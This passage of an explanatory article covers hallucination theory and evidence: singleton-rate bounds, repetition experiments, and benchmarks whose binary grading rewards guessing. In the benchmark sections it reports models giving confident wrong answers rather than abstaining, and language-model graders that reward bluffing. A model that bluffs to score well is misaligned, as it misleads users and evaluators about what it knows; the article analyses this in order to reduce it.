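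This requirement is weaker than full calibration, because it concerns one threshold instead of every probability the model might assign. Developers can estimate $\delta$ by sampling responses from the training text and from the model, then comparing how often the model's probability for a response exceeds the threshold in each sample.

### The minimum error rate for arbitrary facts

To get a number from this result, we need to know how well the best possible classifier would do. Kalai and colleagues work this out for arbitrary facts, where the right answer to each question is chosen at random from a set of possible answers, independently of the answers to other questions. The training data contains $N$ questions with responses, some of which may be "I don't know". A question is a singleton if it appears with an answer exactly once in the data, and the singleton rate $\text{sr}$ is the number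 of singletons divided by $N$.

Kalai and colleagues' proof uses the fact that a trained model can't depend on the answers to questions that were missing from its training data. It makes no difference whether those answers are chosen before or after training, so the proof fixes the model first and then draws them at random. Whatever the classifier accepts or rejects on those questions, it will be wrong half the time on average. Its error rate is therefore at least about half the missing mass, and the singleton rate estimates the missing mass.

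The resulting theorem holds for any training algorithm, with a probability of at least 99 percent:

$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta.$$

The second term is the ratio of valid to wrong responses, where $m$ is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The third term allows for a training set that happens to have more or fewer singletons than expected. The last term is the miscalibration defined earlier. The error rate is an average over questions, weighted by how often they occur in the training data, so it could be much higher for users who mostly ask about obscure people.

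Kalai and colleagues say that if the singleton rate for birthdays is 20 percent, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20 percent of birthdays. This figure leaves out the correction terms. With 364 wrong dates, the second term is only 0.0055, but the third can be large. The table shows the minimum error rate before subtracting $\delta$, with $N$ counting only examples about birthdays.

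| Training examples | Allowance for chance | Minimum error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.90 | none |
| 1 million | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 0.18 |
| 10 billion | 0.002 | 0.19 |

The theorem gives no minimum error rate below about 330,000 training examples. The proof can't rule out, with 99 percent confidence, that models trained on less data make fewer errors, but it doesn't show that they do. The constants come from general inequalities that hold for any distribution of questions, and they are probably much larger than a typical case requires.

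The number of possible answers also matters. If the question asks only for the month of birth, there are 11 wrong answers, and the second term rises to 0.18. With a singleton rate of 0.2 and unlimited data, the minimum error rate is then 0.02, although a calibrated model that guesses at random would be wrong about 18 percent of the time. For yes-or-no questions the second term is 2, so the theorem gives no useful minimum. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple-choice questions that applies with as few as two options.

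The new theorem replaces a factor of 300 in the 2024 bound with 2, so it gives a useful minimum error rate for birthdays. It also subtracts miscalibration at only one threshold, but it subtracts more for chance. For lunches, where the number of possible falsehoods is enormous, the 2024 bound can therefore be the stronger one. With 10,000 documents and a singleton rate of 0.2, it gives a minimum of 0.13 before subtracting miscalibration, while the new theorem gives none.

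### The errors fall on facts the model never saw

The theorem uses the fraction of birthdays that appear only once to estimate how much is missing from the training data. It is easily misread as a claim about weak gradients, in which the model gets a fifth of the birthdays wrong because that fifth appear only once and one appearance is not enough to learn them. Even specialists use wording that invites this misreading. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) states that an arbitrary fact "must be learned through repetition", although its own theory correctly uses facts seen once to estimate what is missing.

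In fact, the theorem assumes nothing about how many examples a model needs. It applies even to a learner that remembers every fact after seeing it once. Kalai and colleagues describe such a learner to show that the minimum can't be raised much. If the training data answered a question, this learner knows the answer. If not, it says "I don't know" as often as the training distribution does for that question, and otherwise picks one of the possible answers at random. It is perfectly calibrated, and with a probability of at least 99 percent its error rate is no more than

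$$\text{sr}\left(1 - \frac{1}{M+1}\right) + \frac{13}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

Here $M$ is the largest number of wrong answers to any question. For a singleton rate of 0.2 and 100 million birthday examples, the upper bound is 0.201, close to the lower bound of 0.18. With a million examples, the bounds are further apart, at 0.08 and 0.21.

In the example with ten documents, this learner always gets Dora, Emil and Finn right. It makes errors only about people whom none of the ten documents mention. The calculation counts Dora, Emil and Finn to estimate how many future documents will be about people not yet mentioned.

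The table uses the earlier case of a million people and a million documents to compare the learner that remembers everything with one that remembers only what it has seen at least twice. Each learner answers one question about every person and always gives a date.

| Times a person appears in training | People | Errors if one example is enough | Errors if two are necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 368,000 | 367,000 | 367,000 |
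| Once | 368,000 | 0 | 367,000 |
| Twice or more | 264,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Overall error rate | | 37% | 73% |

The singleton rate is 37 percent for both learners because they trained on the same documents. The first learner makes no errors on the singletons, and its error rate is still 37 percent. The second learner makes additional errors because it forgets rare facts, and the theorem doesn't cover forgetting. Real language models are often more like the second learner or worse. In Lu and Zhang's runs with web text, for instance, models rarely learned facts with eight or fewer exposures, so their error rates on arbitrary facts can be far above the minimum.

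In a December 2025 talk on the work of Kalai and colleagues, Vempala said that for arbitrary facts, a model's hallucination rate is at least as high as the share of valid data it hasn't seen in training. He didn't mention singletons, the facts seen only once in training. His summary is better than one that uses them, because it gives the reason for the errors and leaves out the method of estimating them.

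A better optimizer or a larger model could make the second learner match the first and halve its error rate, but neither would reduce it further. Copying every document wouldn't help either, because it would add no birthdays and leave the missing mass unchanged. It would also remove all the singletons, so the Good–Turing estimate would wrongly fall to zero, since the estimate requires independent draws and copies aren't independent. To get below 37 percent, the learner would need documents about more people, or it would have to stop guessing.

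### Models that can escape the minimum

Kalai and colleagues wrote in their announcement of these results that hallucinations are not inevitable, because language models can abstain when they are uncertain. The press sometimes described the results as proof that hallucinations will never go away. heise online's *OpenAI Paper* summarized the announcement but reported that eliminating hallucinations seemed impossible and that OpenAI now said so itself.

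In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have had no post-training. They describe a program that never hallucinates because it answers only from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. But this program is not a calibrated model of any large body of text.

The learner that remembers everything can avoid all errors in the same way, by saying "I don't know" whenever the training data didn't answer a question. If the missing mass is 0.2 and the training distribution always gives an answer, its $\delta$ is also 0.2, because the learner abstains on a fifth of the questions, where a typical document would have given a date. This miscalibration is desirable, since it means only that the model no longer imitates the text. Vempala said in the same talk that post-training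 could in principle reduce hallucination to zero. In practice this depends partly on whether developers' tests reward guessing.

Adding statements like "I don't know" to the pretraining data is not enough to prevent these errors, because the theorem already allows for any number of them. A calibrated model learns to abstain on a question as often as the people who wrote its training text did, but what those people didn't know has little to do with which facts are missing from the training data. An obituary writer knows the person's date of birth and includes it, so a model that imitates obituaries will also give a date for people it has never read about.

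The evidence that base models are calibrated is fairly good. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test after pretraining, but much less so after reinforcement learning. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested whether this extends to answers in the model's own words. They asked each model the same question many times, grouped answers with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. The models had 0.5 to 70 billion parameters and were tested on four sets of questions.

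Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably calibrated, but post-trained models and base models that reasoned step by step before answering often weren't. Nakkiran and colleagues expect calibration only where a model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. A model that still has to work out the answer usually can't do this. Their measure covers a model's most frequent answer, whereas $\delta$ depends on all responses above a very low probability threshold, so the two may disagree. The results still support applying the bound to base models that answer directly, but not to the chatbots most people use.

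The same minimum doesn't apply to a model that looks things up, because the theorem covers only what a model can learn from its $N$ training examples. Such a model can find a birthday that appears on a web page. But some birthdays aren't on any page, and when a search fails, the model still has to guess or abstain.

The theorem also simplifies reality by assuming that the training data contains no falsehoods, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that people ask questions with the same frequencies as in training. Kalai and colleagues expect error rates to be even higher where these assumptions fail. Kalai and Vempala are less sure that real conditions always raise the error rate. They suggest that having several facts in one document might make hallucination less likely, and point out that some facts are partly predictable. For example, if a person eats the same lunch every day,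 a model that has learned this habit could be right about a lunch it had never read about.

Uzunoglu and colleagues extend this point to scientific discoveries, which are also absent from the training data. Under the original assumptions, a model could almost never make a discovery, because every unseen statement is equally likely to be true and nearly all are false. They assume instead that there is a limited set of plausible candidates, each with a moderate chance of being true. If that chance is one half, a model that proposes such candidates should make one discovery for every false statement. If it is 10 percent, the model should make one for every nine. The missing mass still determines how many of the model's statements must be absent from its training data, but it no longer implies that nearly all of those statements are false.

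Some common hallucinations need another explanation. Chatbots are known for inventing references to books and articles, but most publications probably appear in the training data several times, for example on the author's website, in a publication index and in the reference lists of other papers. The singleton rate for references should therefore be low, and the theorem would give a minimum error rate near zero. The same is true of the capitals of countries, which models rarely get wrong. Invented references don't contradict the theorem, because the error rate can be much higher than the minimum, but missing data can't be the main reason for them.

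Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity may be a cause, because a model has to store many things besides titles. This agrees with Smith and colleagues' finding that larger models recall more obscure papers. The comparison with classification also covers such cases, because a classifier can fail for lack of a suitable model as well as lack of data. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model that sees only the previous two words and has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" or "his mind". It sees the same two words, "out of", when the sentence begins with "He", so if both versions are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time, however many examples it has seen.

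## Experiments that vary the share of facts seen once

The birthday bound sets a minimum error rate for a calibrated model, but it doesn't show that error rates rise and fall with the singleton rate. To test whether they do, researchers have built training sets with different singleton rates and counted the false statements that models produce. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, first tested n-gram models, which predict each word from the one or few words before it, and then tested language models.

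### Films that share a director

They took 20,000 film records from the IMDb database, each consisting of an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. In the experiment, these records were the only true statements. For each record they drew a number of copies from a Pareto distribution, whose density is

$$f(x) = \frac{\gamma\,x_m^{\gamma}}{x^{\gamma+1}} \quad \text{for } x \ge x_m.$$

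Here $x_m$ is the smallest possible value, and $\gamma$ determines how quickly larger values become rare. A few records get a huge number of copies when $\gamma$ is small, but all records get about the same number when it is large. The training set was 5,000 random draws, with replacement, from all the copies.

Lowering $\gamma$ from 4 to 1 reduced the singleton rate from about 80 percent to about zero. The upper figure is close to the rate expected if all 20,000 records are equally common. A draw is a singleton when none of the other 4,999 draws picks the same record, which in that case has a probability of $(1-1/20{,}000)^{4{,}999}$, or 78 percent.

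Miao and Kearns mainly used a bigram model, which chooses each entry based only on the previous one. It stores which entries follow each other but not which pairs belong to the same film. If the training set contains two films by one director, the model can begin with the first film and end with the genre and year of the second. They counted every generated record that wasn't among the original 20,000 as a hallucination.

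In the first version of the paper, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to 45 percent as the singleton rate went from 0 to 80 percent. In the 2026 revision, it rose from about 0 to 50 percent as the singleton rate went from 0 to 100 percent. Normal distributions, which make most records about equally common, produced singleton rates only between 70 and 90 percent, where the correlation between the two rates was much weaker.

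The direction of the result agrees with the theorem, but the numbers test it only weakly. The models hallucinated only about half as often as the singleton rate would suggest, which the theorem allows because it subtracts miscalibration. With 80 percent singletons, 45 percent hallucinations and an allowance of 0.10 for chance, the theorem requires only that the model's miscalibration be at least 0.25. A bigram model can easily be that miscalibrated if it gives too much probability to the records it has seen. Miao and Kearns found that miscalibration was low when the singleton rate was low and rose with it.

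The type of model can matter as much as the data. Das and Srivastava repeated the experiment with Miao and Kearns's set of 10,000 records of people, each with seven details such as date of birth and employer. Models that used at least the previous three steps rarely produced a record that wasn't in their training set, so they rarely hallucinated. This is consistent with the theorem, because a model that mostly repeats its training data is badly miscalibrated. However, the singleton rate alone doesn't predict how often a model will be wrong.

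Miao and Kearns also tested Gemini without training it. They put more than 1,000 invented statements into its prompt, each combining random numbers, made-up names and strings of letters, and had it generate more. Hallucinations became more frequent as the share of singletons in the prompt rose from 10 to 90 percent. Any new combination of random strings is almost certain to be false, so the experiment mainly measures how often Gemini copied a statement exactly and provides little evidence about what a model learns in training.

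### Repeating 6 percent of the examples

Because the theorem subtracts miscalibration, making a model less calibrated should allow it to hallucinate less, even if the singleton rate stays the same. Miao and Kearns tested this by choosing 312 of the 5,000 training examples, about 6 percent, and adding them to the bigram model's counts once more. They still calculated the singleton rate from the original draws, so it didn't change.

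When the researchers repeated some of the training examples, miscalibration rose sharply and hallucination fell, in some cases by half. The effect was largest for training sets with many facts that appeared only once. As the researchers repeated more of the examples, both values gradually returned to their starting levels, because doubling every count leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

This fits the theorem because a model's probabilities must add up to 1. Any extra probability the repeated examples get must come from other statements, including false ones the model would have put together from parts of different films.

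Halving is still a surprisingly large effect for one extra copy, which raises these examples' share of the counts only from 6.2 to 11.7 percent. The pseudocode in the first version may explain it, because the last step describes the stored numbers as probabilities, not counts. If the program added 1 to a starting probability of 0.0002 instead of to a count, the 312 examples would together get more than 99 percent of the starting probability, a far stronger intervention than repeating 6 percent of the data once.

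The results for language models are more mixed. In the revised version, Miao and Kearns fine-tuned two small models. Repeating 5 percent of the examples ten times reduced hallucination by about 40 percent in T5-Small. In GPT-2, repetition early in training reduced it by 8 to 10 percent, but repetition late in training increased it. The theorem can't explain this difference because it describes only the finished model, not the order of its training data. Late repetition may have made GPT-2 forget facts it had seen only once, which would add errors that the theorem doesn't cover.

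Fine-tuning on new facts can cause hallucinations in another way. Miao and Kearns cite a 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues, who found that language models learn unfamiliar facts slowly and that their hallucinations increase in proportion to what they learn. Experiments that teach a trained model invented facts may therefore measure this effect as well as the one in the theorem.

### What repetition costs

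Suppose all facts are equally common and a model reproduces its training data exactly, including the copies. If 5 percent of the facts appear ten times, they make up 50 of every 145 examples, or 34 percent. The model generates them seven times as often as it should and gives every other fact only 69 percent of its proper probability. On new text with the original frequencies, its loss is about 0.26 nats per fact higher than that of a calibrated model. Its miscalibration is 0.29, so under the theorem, the hallucination rate could fall by up to 29 percentage points.

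The copies also make the training set 45 percent longer. Miao and Kearns acknowledge costs in both accuracy and computing.

A more basic limitation is that the n-gram models weren't asked about particular films, so repetition could reduce the share of false statements by making the repeated films appear more often in the output. Repetition added no information about any other film, so it wouldn't help a model answer a question about a fact missing from its training data.

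Miao and Kearns suggest that developers reconsider how aggressively they remove duplicates from training data, and perhaps bring back selected copies in post-training. The n-gram results alone are a weak reason for this, since a chatbot's developers usually can't control what people ask about. The T5-Small result is more encouraging, but the same treatment can do harm at the wrong time, as it did with GPT-2.

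### Singletons and scientific discoveries

A statement that isn't in the training data can also be a discovery. Uzunoglu and colleagues tested whether models trained on more singletons make more discoveries, as their extension of the theory predicts.

The first dataset came from the Materials Project, a public database. Models were trained on a snapshot from November 2024 and tested on formulas that first appeared in a snapshot from September 2025. Here a singleton is a set of elements, called a chemical system, that occurs in only one training example. Water and hydrogen peroxide, for instance, belong to the same system because both consist of hydrogen and oxygen.

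The second set contained 200-base DNA sequences, with measurements of how a small edit changed each sequence's activity in three types of human cell. DNA sequences don't fall into natural groups, so the researchers counted a sequence as a singleton if it shared no more than 150 bases with any other in the training set.

For both materials and DNA, the researchers built training sets of equal size in which the share of facts seen once ranged from 0 to 100 percent. They fine-tuned two open models, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 3 12B, first on 10,000 materials or 20,000 DNA sequences, then on 4,000 more examples with explanations written by Claude Opus 5. An answer counted as a discovery only if it exactly matched the recorded formula or edit.

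Both models made more discoveries in both subjects as the share of singletons increased. The table shows how often gpt-oss-20b found the right material in at least one of 16 attempts, with and without information about the positions of its atoms.

| Share of singletons in training | With atom positions | Without atom positions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 21.3% | 13.9% |
| 50% | 22.5% | 15.3% |
| 100% | 27.8% | 20.6% |

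Variety alone doesn't seem to explain the increase. In another experiment, every training set had 10,000 examples from the same 5,000 chemical systems. The researchers varied only how evenly the examples were spread over the systems, and discoveries still increased with the share of singletons.

The study didn't test whether the theory predicts the right numbers. The theory's bounds depend on how likely a plausible candidate is to be true, which Uzunoglu and colleagues say is difficult to estimate. With no singletons, the theory's upper limit on discoveries shrinks to little more than the calibration error, yet the model found 21 percent of the materials. This doesn't refute the limit, which applies to a single statement drawn from the model and not to the best of 16 attempts. The theorem's definition of a singleton also differs from the study's, because the theorem counts individual facts,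 and a formula can appear only once even if its chemical system is common.

The researchers also set the singleton rate by choosing which examples to include. This rate estimates the missing mass only when examples are drawn independently, so it does not estimate it here. The experiment shows that a training set spread over many rare systems helps a model find new materials, but it is therefore weaker evidence that missing mass is the reason.

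Two further results fit the theory better. When the researchers tested gpt-oss-20b on unseen materials from the same snapshot as its training data, more singletons led to more discoveries and also more hallucinations. The theory predicts this because both come from the probability a model gives to statements it hasn't seen. On the later snapshot, 98 to 99 percent of the model's answers were new whatever the singleton rate, so that share could hardly rise. There, more singletons led to more discoveries and fewer hallucinations.

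When the model went through the second-stage examples three or five times instead of once, discoveries no longer increased with the singleton rate. Calibration error did increase with it, as the researchers had expected. Extra passes improved discovery when there were few singletons, but a single pass was best when there were many. Repetition may thus reduce hallucinations in some models, but it can also lead to fewer discoveries.

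### A bound based on what the model says

The missing mass describes the world as well as the training data, so developers can only estimate it. Das and Srivastava's innovation rate is easier to measure, because it is simply the share of a model's statements that aren't in its training data. If a model gives its unseen statements a total probability of $g(U)$, they proved that with a probability of at least $1-\delta$

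$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge g(U)\left(1-\frac{K}{\delta\,|U|}\right).$$

Here $K$ is the largest possible number of true statements and $|U|$ is the number of statements missing from the training data. The proof assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. At most $K$ of them are true, so each has a chance of at most $K/|U|$. No matter how the model spreads its probability over unseen statements, on average at most that fraction of it can go to true ones.

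By contrast, Kalai and Vempala's bound under the same assumptions subtracts an amount that grows with the number of training documents, $n$:

$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge \text{missing mass} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{K(n+1)}{\delta\,|U|}.$$

Suppose there are a million true statements and 100 billion unseen statements, and we want 99 percent confidence ($\delta = 0.01$). The last term is then $(n+1)/1{,}000$. At 999 documents it reaches 1, and the bound is uninformative because it only guarantees that the hallucination rate is at least zero or some negative number. Even at almost zero confidence, the bound is uninformative once $n$ exceeds $|U|/K - 1$, which is about 100,000 here.

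The new bound doesn't depend on $n$. With the same numbers, a model that innovates in 20 percent of its statements must hallucinate in at least 19.98 percent. Kalai and Vempala removed $n$ differently, by assuming that every unseen statement also has the same expected probability of appearing in a document. Das and Srivastava don't need this assumption, but their bound is much weaker when expressed in terms of missing mass, because they must divide the missing mass by $K+1$. With a million true statements, the result is close to zero. Their bound is therefore useful mainly to someone who can measure the innovation rate directly.

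It also depends heavily on the assumption that nothing in the data makes one unseen statement more plausible than another. This assumption is reasonable for birthdays but wrong for sums, and Uzunoglu and colleagues replaced it to allow for discoveries.

Das and Srivastava tried to test a case where the assumption fails. They trained n-gram models on 2,350 short customer reviews, then asked a person and four language models whether the generated texts could be reviews. The share of texts that the judges rejected closely followed the innovation rate. But this test measures whether a text reads like a review, not whether it is true. A fluent model could write thousands of new, convincing but false reviews, and the test would count no hallucinations.

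### When hallucination can become negligible

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) address a different argument in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, although their conclusion seems to be the opposite. Some researchers have used computability theory to prove that, for some sets of correct answers, every language model must be wrong on infinitely many inputs. Suzuki and colleagues accept this but point out that infinitely many inputs can still be extremely unlikely. For example, if the number $i$ has probability $(1/2)^i$, the infinitely many numbers above 20 have a total probability of about one in a million.

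They then prove that with enough correct training data, the probability of a hallucination can be made as small as one likes. The learner in the proof stores every question in the training data with its answer and returns an empty text for any other question. As the training set grows, it eventually contains nearly every question that anyone is likely to ask.

The formula from Suzuki and colleagues requires more than $10^{19}$ examples to reach 1 percent errors with 99 percent confidence on questions of up to ten characters, using 26 letters and a space. They say that such sizes are unavoidable if one assumes nothing about language, and that they don't mean this as a practical recipe.

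Kalai and Vempala take a training set of a given size and work out what follows from the facts it leaves out, while Suzuki and colleagues let the training set grow until it leaves out almost nothing that people will ask about. The missing mass then approaches zero, and so does the minimum error rate in Kalai and Vempala's theorem, which means both results can be true.

Kalai and Vempala assume that the training documents come from the same distribution as future ones. Facts are missing only because any finite sample leaves some out, and it will keep leaving out birthdays as long as new people are born. Suzuki and colleagues set this work aside because they describe it as concerning training data that differs from the real world, which isn't quite right.

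Suzuki and colleagues need so much data partly because they count the learner's empty text as a hallucination unless it is an acceptable answer. If they counted it as an abstention, the learner would never hallucinate.

### The measurement that is still missing

No published study appears to have measured the singleton rate in a frontier model's pretraining data and compared it with that model's errors. The 20 percent singleton rate for birthdays that Kalai and colleagues use is hypothetical, and they refer to Miao and Kearns for evidence. Das and Srivastava note that developers of commercial models rarely make their training data available, which is the obvious obstacle to such a study.

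Researchers could try to measure the share of facts seen once in the training data of open models. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) uses a public index of Dolma, a collection of training text, to search the pretraining data of OLMo models. With such an index, researchers could search for a sample of people and count how many documents give each person's date of birth.

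Counting the facts that appear only once in the training text would be difficult. A fact can appear in many different wordings, and a name and a date can appear in the same document without being connected. Copies of a page would have to count as one document. The test questions would need the same mix of famous and obscure people as the training text. The model would also have to be a base model, because calibration is a reasonable assumption for base models.

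The comparison could separate two causes of error that are hard to tell apart in a finished model. If the singleton rate for birthdays were 20 percent and the model got 60 percent of birthdays wrong, missing data would account for about a third of the errors. The other 40 percentage points would need another cause, such as the model never learning facts that were in the data or later forgetting them.

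## Tests that reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to abstain when it doesn't know a fact. Kalai and colleagues think it often doesn't because developers choose models, training data and methods partly by test scores, and most tests reward guessing.

### Why guessing beats abstaining

Binary grading gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and an abstention. If a model's best guess has a probability $p$ of being right, guessing scores $p$ on average and abstaining scores 0, so guessing is better whenever $p$ is above zero. Kalai and colleagues prove that this holds whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible responses, as long as one of them is correct. Web search doesn't change the result, because when the search finds nothing, a wrong guess still scores the same as an abstention.

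A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. On 3,650 such questions, a model that always guessed would get about 10 right and 3,640 wrong, and it would rank above a model that always abstained.

On an ordinary test, which counts only correct answers, a model scores higher on average if it guesses about rare facts than if it abstains. Suppose a test has 900 questions about common facts, which a model reliably answers correctly, and 100 about rare facts, where each guess has a 5 percent chance of being right. A version of the model that guesses scores 905 on average, and a version that abstains scores 900. A developer who goes by the score will pick the version that guesses, even though it gives an average of 95 wrong answers and the other gives none. Both versions answer the common questions identically, so no other part of the test offsets the gain from guessing.

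### What a wrong answer has to cost

The classic remedy is to subtract points for errors. If a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-L$, answering earns $p - L(1-p)$ on average. This is above zero only if

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L} = t, \qquad\text{so}\qquad L = \frac{t}{1-t}.$$

Here $t$ is the confidence threshold above which answering is worthwhile. The table shows the thresholds Kalai and colleagues use and what they mean for a model that is 60 percent sure of its answer.

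| Confidence threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score for answering when 60% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

(The 2025 preprint gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2, which is a misprint. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.)

A test can create the same incentive by giving credit for abstaining. If a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns $t$ and a wrong answer earns 0, a model should answer only when its confidence exceeds $t$. Subtracting $t$ from each score and dividing by $1-t$ gives the scores in the penalty version, so both versions rank models in the same order.

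No single confidence threshold suits every question. As Kalai and colleagues point out, an invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than an invented capacity limit for an elevator. OpenAI's Model Spec of December 2025, which describes how its models should behave, only ranked the outcomes, with a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. If a test's instructions don't state the penalty for wrong answers, the model has to guess how cautious to be, so its score depends partly on whether its caution matches the penalty.

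They therefore propose open rubrics, which state the scoring in the question. For example, a question might end with a note that a wrong answer loses one point, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50 percent sure. A single model can then do well under every penalty by adjusting how often it answers. If the penalty is hidden, a model that often abstains will score better under some penalties, and one that rarely abstains will score better under others.

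### Ten influential benchmarks

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks in mid-2025 to find out how common binary grading is. Eight came from two well-known leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard. The other two, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, have their own leaderboards.

| Benchmarks | What earns credit | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR | Choosing the right option | None |
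| BBH | The right option or an exact match | None |
| Omni-MATH, MATH (hardest level) | An answer equivalent to the right one | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | The right option or an equivalent answer | None |
| IFEval | Following instructions about the text's form | None |
| SWE-bench | A software patch that passes its tests | None |
| WildBench | A language model's rating from 1 to 10 | Some |

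Even WildBench may favor guessing. Its grading instructions give a 3 or 4 to responses that don't meaningfully help the user, which would probably include "I don't know", and a 5 or 6 to fair responses with some factual errors or hallucinations. Language models also grade several of the other benchmarks, and they sometimes accept long wrong answers, which rewards bluffing even more.

The ten benchmarks aren't a random sample. HELM's full collection, for instance, includes a test of social bias in which "I don't know" is often the correct answer, but that test is on a separate safety leaderboard. Humanity's Last Exam also reports a calibration error, but this doesn't measure hallucination, because a model that gets every answer wrong and gives its confidence as 0 percent each time has a perfect calibration score.

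Binary grading also suits some tasks better than others. The testing firm Artificial Analysis argues in *AA-Omniscience* (2025) that an attempt that might not work can be useful when a model is writing new software, but that a model should never make up factual information. One reason for the difference is that a programmer can run a patch and see that it fails, whereas an invented birthday looks just like a real one. Kalai and colleagues would still add stated thresholds to SWE-bench, because penalties on a few specialized hallucination tests have little influence if the main tests keep rewarding guesses.

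### Two models on SimpleQA

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions, many of them obscure. Kalai and colleagues used it to compare two small OpenAI models, first with the questions unchanged and then with an added instruction to make a best guess.

| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
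| o4-mini | Guess if unsure | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without the instruction, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. (OpenAI's announcement of the 2025 preprint gives slightly different figures, taken from an earlier run, but the ranking is the same.) GPT-5-mini scores higher if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.08 points, a twelfth of the credit for a right answer.

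The instruction to guess reverses the ranking on accuracy. With it, GPT-5-mini's share of right answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its share of wrong ones by 55.9. If its other answers stayed the same, about 9 percent of the new guesses were right, compared with 43 percent of its answers when it chose which questions to answer. It had therefore abstained on questions it was much less likely to get right, and ordinary accuracy gave it no credit for doing so.

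GPT-5-mini still answered too often for many purposes. With a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, the answers it gave without the instruction would have averaged −0.05 points per question, slightly worse than abstaining on every question.

### Checking an answer against a second one

Kalai and colleagues then asked whether the choice of scoring could discourage a developer from adopting a method that reduces hallucination. In this method, a model answers each question twice, independently, and judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer. Otherwise, it abstains.

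This check would catch many of the pure guesses described earlier. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday. The check would probably be less effective when a model repeats the same wrong answer because it associates that answer with a familiar name, such as Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace.

The researchers tried the check on four models using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with and without a stated rubric. Each table cell shows the average score without the check, then with it.

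| Model | No rubric, no penalty | No rubric, penalty 1 | Open rubric, no penalty | Open rubric, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

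The first column is ordinary accuracy, which the check lowers for every model. Subtracting the second column from the first gives the share of wrong answers. For Gemini 3 Pro, the check reduced this share from 28 to 9 percent, but it also reduced the share of right answers by 10 percentage points. For GPT-5, the share of wrong answers fell from 44 to 14 percent. A developer who reported only accuracy would conclude that the check had made the model worse.

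With open rubrics, the check raises every score. The comparison without a penalty is less convincing than the others because the method changed. When the question says that abstaining earns nothing, the model picks the better of its two answers instead of using the second to decide whether to abstain. The small gains in that column therefore show only that a second attempt helps a little.

The second column also complicates the case for open rubrics, because a penalty of 1 favors the check for all four models even when the question doesn't mention the penalty. An unstated penalty is therefore enough to stop the scoring from discouraging the check. Stating the penalty has a different benefit, because models adapt to it. Without the check, all four scored higher when the penalty was stated, and Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22. Claude Opus 4.5, which abstained on about a third of the questions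 by default, raised its accuracy from 0.37 to 0.46 when the rubric included an instruction to guess.

The four models abstained more as the confidence threshold rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative average scores without the check, so they would have done better to abstain on every question. A negative score with a penalty of 3 means that a model gave fewer than three right answers for every wrong one. Fewer than 75 percent of its answers were therefore right, although it had been told to answer only when it was more than 75 percent sure. The check raised the models' scores at these penalties too.

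Kalai and colleagues concede that ordinary questions without a rubric are closer to real use, because users rarely state a confidence threshold. A model could follow every threshold stated on a test and still guess when a user asks for a birthday without stating one. Tests that state their rubrics would then measure an ability that most conversations don't need. Sorting responses into right, wrong and abstaining also leaves out much of what a careful person does, such as giving an approximate date or saying "I would guess".

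### What training on a score does to a model

A proof about test scores can't show that the scores caused models to guess. OpenAI acknowledges in its announcement that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations", though they set the wrong incentives. Models might guess even without those incentives, because their training text usually gives an answer or because their internal signal of what they have learned is too weak.

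Benchmarks can be responsible for models' guessing only if developers prefer models with higher accuracy and pursuing accuracy makes models guess more. Experiments with reinforcement learning can test the second condition. In reinforcement learning, the model answers questions, a program assigns each answer a reward, and training makes answers with higher rewards more likely. For questions with a known answer, the usual reward has the same form as binary grading.

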